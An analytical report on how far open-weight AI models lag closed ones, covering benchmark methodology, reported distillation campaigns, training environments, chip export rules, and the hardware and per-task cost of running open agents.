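| V4 Pro's chance of success | GPT-5.5's chance of success | Score gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 61% | 51 |
| 50% | 93% | 43 |
| 90% | 99% | 9 |

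On an easy test the score gap almost vanishes. As models improve, every fixed test becomes an easy one, so open models will seem to close in on it whether or not they are catching up. The competition mathematics in CAISI's suite has reached this stage, with V4 Pro within three points of GPT-5.5 on each test. (The ratio applies to single tasks. Average scores on a whole test give smaller ratios, partly because most tests include some tasks that both models solve and some that neither does.)

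Measuring the lag avoids part of this problem because it compares dates, but dates are also unreliable when a test is nearly solved. Crossing from 94% to 95% may depend on one ambiguous question, and an open model that happens to miss it can look months behind.

On a scale with no ceiling, such as the ECI, the lag can also change while the score gap stays the same, because the lag depends on how fast closed models are improving. According to scaling01, Anthropic's models had been gaining 25 points a year and OpenAI's 14.3. A gap of 8 points is therefore a lag of under four months at Anthropic's pace and nearly seven at OpenAI's. If closed models speed up and open models stay 8 points behind, the lag gets shorter.

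### Public and private tests

The lag in Ihle's study is almost twice as long on private tests as on public ones, which is what the sceptics would expect. CAISI's PortBench result fits this pattern. Epoch AI also suspects that open developers train harder for public tests, and warns that its own estimate of a four-month lag may therefore be too short.

But the private tests also differ from the public ones in subject. The private tests include two levels of the research-mathematics test FrontierMath, two versions of the ARC visual puzzles, WeirdML, the trick questions of SimpleBench, a test of long-text comprehension, and METR's time horizons. All three tests the study classes as "reasoning" are private. If open models are worse at unusual reasoning, the private tests would show a longer lag even if nobody had trained on the public ones.

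Some private tests have also been exposed to closed developers. OpenAI had access to FrontierMath material, and the ARC tasks have passed through closed developers' services. Either exposure could have raised closed models' scores early and made the lag appear longer.

Ihle acknowledges that faulty hosting may also lengthen the lag, particularly on private tests, and that careful testers can miss a subtle fault.

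CAISI runs the models itself, but its results still depend on how it sets them up. It used a compressed version of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai seems to serve that version to its customers. On the mathematics tests, GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower without a particular Z.ai prompt specifying how to lay out the answer. A tester who overlooked that prompt might have reported a longer lag.

These faults probably do not explain the whole difference, since people who use open models for daily work notice weaknesses too. Lambert finds them less robust with long texts, and has to clear an agent's context and start again more often than with Claude or Codex. A private test is probably a better guide to how a model will perform on unfamiliar work, but the effect of unfamiliarity may be smaller than the factor of two suggests.

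### Agent tests and general tests

Kimi K3 shows how much the measured gap depends on the kind of test. Moonshot announced the model on 16 July 2026, and the next day Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding. Until then, American officials and executives had relied on estimates of an American lead of six to twelve months.

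K3 was 37 to 49 days behind on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. scaling01's provisional calculation puts it 133 to 161 days behind on the ECI. Raschka's figure from the Progress Index is 95 days, counted from the release of the weights rather than the announcement. K3 still trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older, on FrontierMath.

Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the Intelligence Index. scaling01 sees this as a defect and prefers the ECI, which relies less on hand-picked weights and takes the difficulty of each test into account. The ECI is probably the better measure of general ability, but the argument for it is weaker for agent work. K3's provisional score drew on mathematics, science questions, factual recall and chess puzzles, and only two of its tests, PostTrainBench and APEX-Agents, involved agent work.

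The estimates from SemiAnalysis and Mozilla come closest to agent work. For the agent era, Cloutier and colleagues used Terminal-Bench 2.1, the web-research test BrowseComp-Plus, the coding test DeepSWE, and a banking test from the τ-bench family. Within each era, they set the best result to 100, scaled the others to match, and averaged them with equal weights. Kimi K2.6 overtook Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 overtook GPT-5.2 after six. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on these tests, but the researchers start the era with Opus 4.5 because users found it more reliable. If they had gone by scores alone, the natural headline figure would have been six months.

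Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) derives its 4.4-month gap from growth curves fitted to METR's time horizons. It estimates that the horizon of closed models doubles every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lead means the best closed model can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long as the best open one can. Claude Opus 4.6 has a horizon of about 12 hours, which would put the best open model at about seven. Mozilla adds that either kind of model will do for tasks under eight hours, but this reads too much into the measure, because a model with an eight-hour horizon fails half of eight-hour tasks.

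| Estimate | How much of it is agent work | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Cloutier and colleagues, agent era | All of it | 4.8 and 6 |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Nearly all, mostly technical tasks | 4.4 |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 | Two areas of four: software and cyber | 6 |
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Two areas of five: software and cyber | 8 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | A small part | 4, or 6 by the stricter rule |
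| Ihle, public tests | Mainly Terminal-Bench, one test of nine | 4–6 |
| Ihle, private tests | Mainly METR's horizons, one test of eight | 8–10 |

The longest lag in the table, on private tests, mostly reflects performance in mathematics and reasoning. For agent work in 2026, four to six months is the better-supported range, but it comes largely from public tests and may therefore be too short. Other specialised estimates, including those for cyber skills, are similar or slightly longer. Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture.

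### Closed models that exist before release

All of these methods measure the lag from the date when the public, or at least paying customers, can first use a closed model. The developer has access earlier. For example, Anthropic's staff could use Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it.

Amazon Ergo illustrates how much this could matter. Its weights came out 175 days after Claude Fable 5, the first closed model to reach Ergo's score on the Progress Index. Cloutier and colleagues think Anthropic delayed Fable 5 by 114 days, which would put Ergo 289 days behind, or about nine and a half months. This is an upper limit, because Amazon must also have had Ergo for some time before publishing it, and Fable 5 may be a smaller model derived from Mythos rather than Mythos itself.

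The lag measured from public release is the right figure for a business choosing between products. A government that wants to know how far ahead the leading laboratories are should count from the end of training, though it can seldom learn that date from outside.

Open releases also have a hidden interval, but it usually comes after the announcement, while hosts learn to run the model. Brand was less worried about this than Lambert was, because open developers now give selected hosts the weights and the necessary software changes days or weeks in advance. A year earlier, they mostly published the files and left everyone to work out how to run the model.

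### Whether the lag is growing

Estimates differ more on whether the lag is growing or shrinking than on how long it is. Ihle found that the lag was shortest when R1 appeared in January 2025 and then grew, on both public and private tests. Cloutier and colleagues, by contrast, report halving catch-up times.

Their starting points explain much of this. Open models took about 14 months to match GPT-4 on the ECI and more than a year on WeirdML, so a trend that begins in 2023 slopes downwards almost regardless of what happens later. R1 followed o1-preview unusually quickly, so a trend that begins with R1 is likely to slope upwards. Cloutier and colleagues don't treat R1 as having caught up, because it fell short on their combined score. Their figure for the reasoning era is therefore 8.5 months, while the threshold method gives 4.3. The 4.8-month figure for agents looks like progress compared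 with 8.5 months, but like a standstill compared with 4.3.

The measured lag also depends on whether one uses a combined score or many separate tests. Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, found that the lag on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and drew a trend line that reached zero on the date in the title. When Dborin did the same for 18 separate tests, the average lag had stayed just under five months the whole time. The title was partly a joke, but its prediction can be checked against the comparison Raschka published on that date, in which the best open model was 93 days behind on the related Progress Index.

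Intervals that haven't ended can also distort the estimate. Suppose that in May someone lists the closed models released since January and notes how long open models took to match each one. Every completed interval will be under five months, because any longer ones are still running, so the lag for recent models will seem to have shrunk. Ihle's study instead assigns each interval to the date of the open model that ended it, which allows a fair comparison between years. This method occasionally gives an odd result. Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, has a lag of ten months at one threshold on ARC-AGI-2, because it was the first open model to reach a score that closed models had reached long before.

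Forecasts of the lag have been shaky. In July 2026 scaling01 estimated Mythos Preview's ECI at 161 and extended the trend for Chinese models, projecting that they would reach that score in March 2027. That is 11 months after Mythos was announced, with a range of 8.7 to 14.4 months. The steeper trend for Moonshot's models alone gave 8.6 months. In the same analysis, Chinese models would never overtake American ones on the ECI but would do so on the Intelligence Index in late 2027.

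Later events suggest the forecast for Mythos was too pessimistic about open models. Fable 5 has an ECI of 160, almost the same as the estimate for Mythos. Kimi K3.1 Pro passed Fable 5 on the Progress Index when its weights came out in November, just under seven months after the announcement of Mythos. A higher score on one index doesn't guarantee a higher score on another, so this isn't a proper test, but seven months is shorter than any of the forecasts.

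Mozilla's growth rates are even more favourable to open models. If the horizon of open models doubles every 3.9 months and that of closed models every 5.5, the closed models' 1.74-fold lead would disappear in about 11 months. This projection is a weak basis for planning, because a single closed model with an unusually long horizon would change both the lead and the growth rate, and Mozilla describes its calculation as simplified.

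Raschka's figures for the lag at release show no steady trend: 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, 130 for R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The lag in late 2026 was close to that of summer 2024, although closed models had improved a great deal in between. On general public tests, then, open models have roughly kept pace since mid-2024. The evidence for a growing lag comes mainly from private tests, and Ihle's results end in May 2026, before GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro came out.

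## Why open models keep up, and whether they can continue

Open developers have stayed roughly four to six months behind closed developers on agent work with far less money. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as Z.ai and MiniMax combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), and OpenAI spent even more. Some of the ways open developers may compensate, such as reading published research, are nearly impossible to block. Others depend on access to American models and chips, which American laboratories and the US government set out to restrict in 2026.

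### Following costs less than discovering

AI labs spend most of their computing power on experiments, not on the final training of the models they release. A follower can skip many of these experiments because the leader's success shows which direction works, even if the leader publishes few details. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several developers built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about a tenth of o1's computing power, although its figure for o1 is a guess.

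Epoch AI still doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold difference in computing power. Even a developer that fully understood a new closed model on its release day might need three months to train its own. Z.ai and MiniMax spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, so they evidently have a lot to work out for themselves. Closed laboratories can also copy from open ones, because they can read everything that DeepSeek and Moonshot publish.

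Methods can also leak. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, lists industrial espionage as one of three ways to catch up, along with more computing power and distillation. Public evidence is not enough to judge how much espionage has contributed.

Cloutier and colleagues point out that after GPT-4, OpenAI worked on making its models cheaper and faster rather than smarter, and open models caught up in 2024. That pause made catching up easier, but there was no such pause in the agent era, when OpenAI and Anthropic released a new model every 51 days on average. If training takes three months, a lag of four to six months leaves followers only one to three months to find out what the leader did. So little time suggests that they have other help.

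### What Anthropic and OpenAI allege

Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones. The dispute is about training on a rival's outputs without permission, which the Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) distinguishes from authorised distillation.

On 12 February 2026, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek was using "new, obfuscated methods" to extract results from American models (Taipei Times, 2026). Eleven days later, Anthropic, which does not sell Claude in China, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). It says all three targeted Claude's agentic reasoning, tool use and coding, and that some of the request data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

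In a June letter to US lawmakers, Anthropic accused Alibaba of a still larger campaign between 22 April and 5 June (Uren, 2026, *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*). The next month, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). In September, OpenAI linked Moonshot to an attempt to extract its models' reasoning, which is hidden from customers. *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* (Downing, 2026) reports 16,000 requests from 4,000 accounts.

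| Accuser and date | Developer | Exchanges or requests | Rough number of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 1 billion |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | 26 billion |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | MiniMax | Over 13 million | 100 billion |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Alibaba | 28.8 million | 220 billion |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | People linked to Moonshot AI | 16,000 | 0.1 billion |

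The last column is based on Epoch AI's estimate that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens, or about 7,700 per exchange, and assumes the others' exchanges were the same length. Its figures are only order-of-magnitude estimates.

None of the three developers named in February had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Outside researchers objected that the White House had produced no evidence for its claim about Kimi K3, and some credited Moonshot's own technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, would not confirm the claim (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*). OpenAI later made its own accusation but offered no hard evidence for it (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’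 encryption bypass used in distillation attack*).

Both accusers compete with the companies they accuse, and Anthropic's post describes its evidence but does not include the records. The account is detailed enough to make some distillation likely. The volumes it reports are more doubtful, because the resellers also serve students, professors and programmers, and Anthropic says one network mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests.

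### How much distillation could explain

Distillation can pass a skill from one model to another with little text. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1 into another model, according to Epoch AI. By that standard, the alleged campaigns by Moonshot, MiniMax and Alibaba were all large enough to matter, though 26 billion tokens is less than 0.2% of what Moonshot used to pre-train Kimi K2. Epoch AI's best guess is that distillation can reduce the computing power needed by a developer that is catching up several-fold, but probably not tenfold.

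A distilled model can nearly match its teacher on one test and be much weaker on others. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, the smaller model scored 92.8% on a mathematics test, compared with R1's 97.3%. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, it scored 49.1%, compared with R1's 71.5%. Sceptics suspect that open models in general show the same unevenness when compared with closed ones.

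Distillation is hard to treat as the main explanation, for three reasons. First, DeepSeek's alleged 150,000 exchanges come to about a quarter of the 4 billion tokens, yet DeepSeek-V3.2 scored slightly higher than Kimi K2 Thinking on Epoch AI's general index. DeepSeek may have gained more than the volume suggests, since Anthropic says DeepSeek also used Claude to grade answers during reinforcement learning, and it may have used other companies' models. Second, Moonshot had little time to use Fable 5's outputs for Kimi K3. Fable 5 had been out for only about five weeks when Moonshot announced K3, and US export controls kept customers from using Fable 5 for part of that time. Its outputs could have improved the last stage of K3's training but not the underlying 2.8-trillion-parameter model. Third, agents also learn by trial and error in training environments, which a developer has to build and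 run itself whatever it copies.

K3's weakness at hacking may come from distillation. It scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, against an average of 76.2% for the leading American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that K3 learned from Claude's answers on coding and agent work, while Anthropic's safeguards blocked answers about attacking software. But K3 could also have scored low because Moonshot didn't train it to write exploits. GLM-5.2 doesn't fit the pattern well, because CAISI rated it closer to the closed models on cyber skills than overall.

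The most direct evidence that distillation matters is the delay of Z.ai's GLM-5.5, a model of roughly 3 trillion parameters that the company had planned to release in November 2026. A person familiar with the matter told reporters that the model was delayed partly because safeguards against distillation had improved, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This is one anonymous source, and a model four times the size of its predecessor could be late for many other reasons.

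Uren doubted in July that anyone could shut the supply down. Chinese customers buy access to Claude through resellers at 70% to 90% below the official price, and some resellers cover their costs by selling logs of their customers' conversations to model developers as distillation data. The quality of these logs is a problem, though, because some resellers charge for a frontier model but secretly send requests to a cheaper or open-weight one.

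Labs that train on a closed model's outputs could also switch to an open teacher model. In the desktop experiment by Zhou and colleagues, examples from GPT-5.5 raised a small model's score by 22 points, and examples from an open Qwen model raised it by 13, more than half as much.

### Buying training environments second-hand

Lambert thinks the focus on distillation overlooks training environments, which matter more to how developers now train agents. A few American laboratories pay full price for these environments, and the developers following them, often in China, can later buy the environments at a steep discount. He expects Chinese developers to keep up on any test in the Artificial Analysis index if someone can build an environment that closely matches it.

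The seller can discount later copies because the first buyer has already paid for hiring experts and writing graders. An environment also loses value to the leader once its model solves every task, but the same tasks are still the right difficulty for a follower whose model fails half the time.

Lambert names no sellers, buyers or prices, so his account is hard to check. DeepSeek built most of its 85,267 agent tasks from GitHub or with its own agents, which suggests that a developer doesn't need the market to get tasks in software repair and simple tool use. Lambert, on Interconnects AI, expects open models to stay close only in coding. The market probably matters more in law, accounting and health care, where the raw material is private. A leading laboratory could protect its position in these fields by buying exclusive rights. Open models already do badly at such work, scoring about 1%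 or less on Surge AI's tax tasks.

### Computing power and the chip rule

Epoch AI estimates that open models of 2025 used a small fraction of the computing power of the largest closed ones. A common rule of thumb is that pre-training takes six operations per active parameter per token. For Kimi K2 this gives 6 × 32.6 billion × 15.5 trillion, or 3.0 × 10^24 operations. Epoch AI's figure for K2 Thinking is higher, presumably because it includes later training.

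| Release | Model | Weights | Training compute (10^24 operations) | Epoch Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | Closed | 21 | 126.0 |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Closed | 33 | 142.0 |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | Closed | 500 (speculative) | 147.4 |
| July 2025 | Qwen3-235B, updated | Open | 4.8 | 145.8 |
| August 2025 | gpt-oss-120b | Open | 4.9 | 140.8 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | Closed | 66 (speculative) | 150.0 |
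| November 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Open | 4.2 | 145.6 |
| December 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Open | 4.2 | 146.5 |

GPT-5 took about 16 times as much computing as K2 Thinking, if the guess about GPT-5 is right. But K2 Thinking scored almost 20 points higher than GPT-4 with a fifth of the computing, so better methods and data had more than made up for that difference in under three years. More computing also doesn't guarantee a much better model, since Grok 4 used perhaps 120 times as much as K2 Thinking and scored less than two points higher.

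A simple calculation suggests how distillation and better methods combine. If a follower with a tenth of the leader's computing power caught up in four months through better methods alone, those methods would have to become ten times as efficient in that time, or a thousand times in a year, which isn't believable. If distillation reduces the computing needed fivefold, methods need to become only twice as efficient in four months, or eight times in a year, which is demanding but not absurd. The calculation assumes that the leader uses its chips well, which isn't always true, as Grok 4 shows.

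Developers also need chips for more than training runs. A developer short of chips can run fewer experiments and collect fewer attempts for reinforcement learning, so the American restrictions could do more harm than these modest totals suggest. Chinese companies had been using Nvidia chips without importing them, by renting them in overseas data centres. A US Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 aims to limit their access to large amounts of such computing by requiring licences.

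The Business Times, citing people familiar with Moonshot, reported that the company usually leaves six months between major releases and expects this to become a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. The rule could delay Z.ai's GLM-5.5 until the first quarter of 2027 or later. The newspaper also reported that Asian data centre operators were approaching American customers to replace Chinese demand.

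Longer intervals between releases would increase the average lag even if each new model were as close to the frontier as the last. Kimi K3.1 Pro was about two months behind when its weights came out. If releases were six months apart, the lag would grow from two months to eight before the next model arrived, and average five. If they were a year apart, it would grow from two months to fourteen, and average eight. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) similarly puts the possible lag at up to nine months.

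Smaller updates and other developers' releases would fill some of these intervals. Four days after the rule took effect, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model of 750 billion parameters, and said a new design let it match models three or four times that size. Developers may also find other sources of chips. In April, Epoch AI listed smuggling, renting and, in the longer run, Chinese production as ways around the restrictions, but thought the gap in computing power would probably not narrow much for two or three years.

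### Who chooses to publish

Open models can keep up only if developers with good models publish the weights. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued for open models in a July 2024 essay. But in April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, the first model in a new line, only through its own services, though it reportedly planned to offer open versions eventually.

That choice lengthened the open models' lag by three months. Muse Spark scored 155.1 on the Epoch Capabilities Index about two months after Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex first reached that level. Kimi K2.6, the best open model that month, was five months behind by the same count. The three-month difference is larger than most of those in dispute over how to measure the lag, although the margins of error on the two scores overlap.

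Alibaba's decisions to keep some models closed have mattered less on this index. Qwen3-Max, which it kept closed in September 2025, scored no higher than the open Qwen3-235B, which used about a third as much computing. Its closed Qwen 3.6 Plus, from spring 2026, scored 2.5 points below Kimi K2.6. These decisions matter more in computer use, where Alibaba's best vision model is closed and leads some published results.

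Other companies have moved toward open weights. Baidu was committed to closed models until it published ERNIE 4.5, citing DeepSeek's influence. OpenAI released the open model gpt-oss in August 2025, but two days later it released GPT-5, a closed model that scored nine points higher. A company that sells access to its best model has an obvious reason to publish only a weaker one. Amazon Ergo is a stronger American open model. Amazon earns money from renting out computers as well as from models, so it may have less to lose by giving weights away.

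Government policy could also determine whether open models keep up. Chinese officials were reportedly considering limits on foreign access to the country's best models. If they imposed such limits, how far open models lagged behind closed ones for users outside China would depend on Amazon, OpenAI and any other developers still releasing open weights.

### What would happen to the lag without each cause

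| If followers lost | The lag should | The change should appear first in |
|---|---|---|
| Published or easily guessed methods | Grow for American and Chinese followers alike | The months after a new kind of advance, such as o1 |
| Outputs of closed models | Grow within a release or two | Coding and tool use, but hardly in skills that closed models refuse to show |
| Second-hand training environments | Grow on newer professional work, but little on coding | Tasks in tax, law and health care |
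| Overseas chips | Grow gradually, for Chinese developers only | New and larger base models, rather than updates to old ones |
| Developers willing to publish | Jump at once | The gap between a company's own closed and open models |

Several of these changes are happening at once, which makes their effects harder to separate. American laboratories improved their safeguards against distillation in the same months that the chip rule arrived, so a slowdown among Chinese developers in 2027 could come from either. American open models are a useful comparison because the chip rule does not target their developers. If Amazon's and OpenAI's open models fall behind as quickly as Moonshot's, secrecy about methods or exclusive training environments would be a better explanation than the chip rule.

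GLM-5.5 will be an early test of whether Z.ai is held back more by a shortage of chips or by the loss of closed models' outputs. If its smaller updates keep improving while the large model remains delayed, the chip shortage is the more likely cause. If the large model arrives but is no better than GLM-5.4 at coding and tool use, the loss of those outputs would be the more likely cause.

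## Who can run an open-weight agent: hardware, price and access

Anyone can download Kimi K2 Thinking, but few people own a computer that can run it. Most users of large open-weight models either pay a hosting company to run the weights or buy a product built on them. Cost, privacy and the risk of losing access depend on whether users run the weights themselves, pay a host or use a finished product.

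### The memory a model needs

To run at a useful speed, a model needs enough fast memory for all its parameters, including those of experts it is not currently using. At 4 bits, or half a byte, per parameter, K2 Thinking's 1.04 trillion parameters would take up 520 GB. The actual file is 594 GB because Moonshot rounded only the experts' weights to 4 bits. Eight Nvidia H100 chips with 80 GB each have 640 GB in total, so K2 Thinking barely fits. The remaining 46 GB has to hold the running software and the text of every session in progress. If the software takes about 2 GB on each chip, about 30 GB is left for text, which is not much for a model that can read 256,000 tokens and may serve several people at once.

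The table shows the same calculation for other models. All sizes except K2 Thinking's are based on 4 bits for every parameter, so the real files would be somewhat larger.

| Model | Total parameters | Weights (GB) | Smallest hardware that holds the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A typical small model | 30B | 15 | One 32 GB consumer card |
| gpt-oss-120b | 117B | 59 | One 80 GB chip |
| GLM-4.5 | 355B | 178 | Three 80 GB chips |
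| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 671B | 336 | Five 80 GB chips |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 1.04T | 594 | Eight 80 GB chips |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8T | 1,400 | Eighteen 80 GB chips |

An H100 costs $25,000 or more, while a top consumer card costs about $2,000, according to *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026). At that H100 price, the chips for K2 Thinking would cost at least $200,000 and those for K3.1 Pro at least $450,000, not counting the servers. The paper notes that running a dependable service also takes expertise in choosing hardware and setting up the software.

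An organisation can rent the chips instead. Lambert's rough guess for running an 8-trillion-parameter model is $100 per chip per day, or $800 for eight chips. Moonshot charged $0.60 per million tokens of new input, $0.15 for input its servers had already processed, and $2.50 for output. If 90% of an agent's tokens are repeated input, 9% are new input and 1% are output, a million tokens cost about $0.21. At that price, renting eight chips would save money only above roughly 3.7 billion tokens a day, if they could handle that many. Few organisations have that much work for one model. For the rest, running a large model themselves costs more, and the main reasons to do it are privacy and control.

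### Agents on a single consumer card

In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on one gaming graphics card matched the best closed models of 6 to 12 months earlier. The average lag was 6.3 months on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a little over seven months on two tests of knowledge and reasoning, and 12.4 months in a ranking based on users' votes for the better chat answer. Epoch AI warned that small open models are more likely to be tuned for particular tests, so the real lag may be longer.

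None of the four measures was mainly a test of agents. Agents also need more memory than Epoch AI allowed for. Its sum is

memory = weights + cache + overhead

where the cache stores intermediate results for every token the model has read, so that it doesn't have to process them again. Epoch AI assumed a text of 8,000 tokens, for which the cache takes about 7 GB. On a 32 GB card, a 30-billion-parameter model and the overhead use about 18 GB, which leaves room for some 15,000 tokens.

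Agents read far more than that. The average agent request carried 86,200 tokens in October 2026, according to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026), an analysis of traffic on a marketplace that gives developers access to hundreds of models. By Epoch AI's assumptions, the cache alone for a request of that size would take about 76 GB, more than twice the card's memory. That figure is pessimistic because many newer models store much less per token, and a harness can summarise or drop old text. But a card with enough memory for chat may still have too little for an agent working through a large software project.

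Qwen 3.8 27B is small enough to run on a consumer graphics card, and Willison (2026) had run it on a laptop by early November. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, it came close to the OSWorld score Claude Sonnet 4.5 had achieved about a year earlier, but it scored almost nothing on the long tasks in OSWorld 2.1. The lag of about a year seems to hold for agents on short, familiar tasks, but small models are not yet close on long ones.

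Osman (2026), an advocate of local AI, predicts in *The Desktop Frontier* that one RTX 5090, a 32 GB card, will run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 in roughly 18 months. Even on that forecast, this would happen in late 2027 at the earliest, about two years after the release of Claude Opus 4.5, the closed model that Lambert treats as GLM-5.2's equal for agent work.

### What a completed task costs

Hosts charge by the token, but a business pays for finished work. The figure to compare is

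cost per completed task = (tokens per attempt × price per token) / success rate

A low price per token can therefore hide a high cost if the model uses many tokens or often fails.

Moonshot's K2 Thinking used 140 million tokens to complete the tests in the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, according to *Top Agentic Results, Open Weights*. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, another open model, used 62 million. K2 Thinking's tokens also cost almost four times as much on average, so the tests cost $356 to run, almost nine times DeepSeek's $41. They cost $913 with GPT-5, the closed model that K2 Thinking nearly matched on agent work, or about 2.5 times as much as with K2 Thinking.

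Open models haven't always been cheaper. In September 2025 NIST reported that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance on 13 tests. By the spring of 2026 the result had mostly reversed. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model of similar ability and price, and found V4 Pro cheaper on five of seven tests. V4 Pro ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

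The price comparison depends heavily on how much of the input is cached. DeepSeek charged $1.74 per million tokens of new input, compared with OpenAI's $0.75, but its price for cached input was $0.0145, compared with OpenAI's $0.075. Most of an agent's input is repeated, because it sends its instructions, files and earlier results back to the model at every step. The table uses CAISI's prices and assumes that output makes up 1% of tokens, as it did for agents on OpenRouter in October.

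| Share of tokens read from the cache | DeepSeek V4 Pro, per million tokens | GPT-5.4 mini, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1.76 | $0.79 |
| 90% | $0.20 | $0.18 |
| 95% | $0.12 | $0.15 |

DeepSeek's model becomes cheaper when the cache supplies about 92% of the tokens. At 95% it costs a fifth less, but needing a quarter more tokens for the same job would cancel that saving. How well the harness and the host reuse earlier text can affect the cost as much as the choice of model.

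CAISI compared costs only on tasks that both models solved, which leaves out the cost of failed attempts. This omission hardly matters for software repair, where V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini succeed about equally often, but it matters a great deal for harder professional work. On Surge AI's tax tasks, Claude Sonnet 5.5 succeeded nine times as often as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, so DeepSeek's model would have to cost a ninth as much per attempt to match Sonnet's cost per success, and someone would still have to check many more failed returns. Kimi K3 passed none of the tasks, so it wouldn't be worth using for them at any price.

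An open model can be much cheaper to use than a closed one that succeeds about as often. DSHR's Blog (2026) describes an experiment in which the two best models were Claude Fable 5, which cost $48.99, and Kimi K3, which cost $11.99. At these prices, K3 would cost less per completed task if it succeeded more than about a quarter as often as Claude Fable 5, though a single experiment is weak evidence.

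Companies report similar savings. Lindy, a San Francisco start-up with 25 employees, had been spending more on AI models than on wages. In June 2026 it replaced Claude with DeepSeek V4 as its default model, and it says its costs fell by about 95%, with equally reliable calls and slightly slower answers. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase made GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.7 the defaults for its engineers and moved routine work such as code review and document summaries to them. It cut its AI spending by almost half while using more tokens. *美国企业开源AI支出89%流向中国模型，调用量连续28周超美国* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), describes both cases based on the companies' own accounts.

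These comparisons go out of date quickly because the price of reaching a given test score falls five- to tenfold a year, according to *The Price of Progress* (2025). By the time an open model matches a leading closed one, the closed developer may sell a smaller model that is just as good. It is more useful for a buyer to compare the open model with that smaller one, as CAISI did, than with last year's flagship.

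### Renting a model for an existing tool

People who rent an open model can change hosts without changing models. OpenRouter counted 131 hosts on its marketplace in 2026, up from 78. Renters have less privacy than people who run the weights themselves. They also have less control over quality, because copies of the same model on different hosts can differ in how reliably they call tools.

Renters can also use a harness made for a closed model. Lambert ran GLM-5.2 in Anthropic's Claude Code through the host Fireworks and found it very easy to set up. However, Claude Code sometimes tried to send the model an image, which made the session unusable until he cleared the agent's context. Developers of open models can benefit from Anthropic's heavy investment in Claude Code, at least while Anthropic lets other models work in it.

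Many people use open-weight models through products, without choosing them. The coding tool Cursor built its own model on a Chinese open-weight one, with Fireworks supplying computing for the extra training, according to *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026), an article in the Chinese outlet Guancha (观察者网) about a survey by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures. Cursor's customers got an agent adapted to their work without needing chips or expertise of their own.

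Few companies adapt models in this way. In Menlo's survey of 400 decision-makers at American companies in September 2026, 10% of AI developers trained models further, up from 6% a year earlier, and 91% of those relied on outside partners. Most businesses that use the freedom to modify a model, one of the main arguments for open weights, therefore do so through a small number of specialist firms.

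### Who can lose access

A closed developer can refuse customers or withdraw a model. Anthropic had already refused to serve companies in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran (Dawn, *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities*, 2025). In September 2025, it extended the ban to companies with majority Chinese ownership, including their operations abroad (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms*, 2025).

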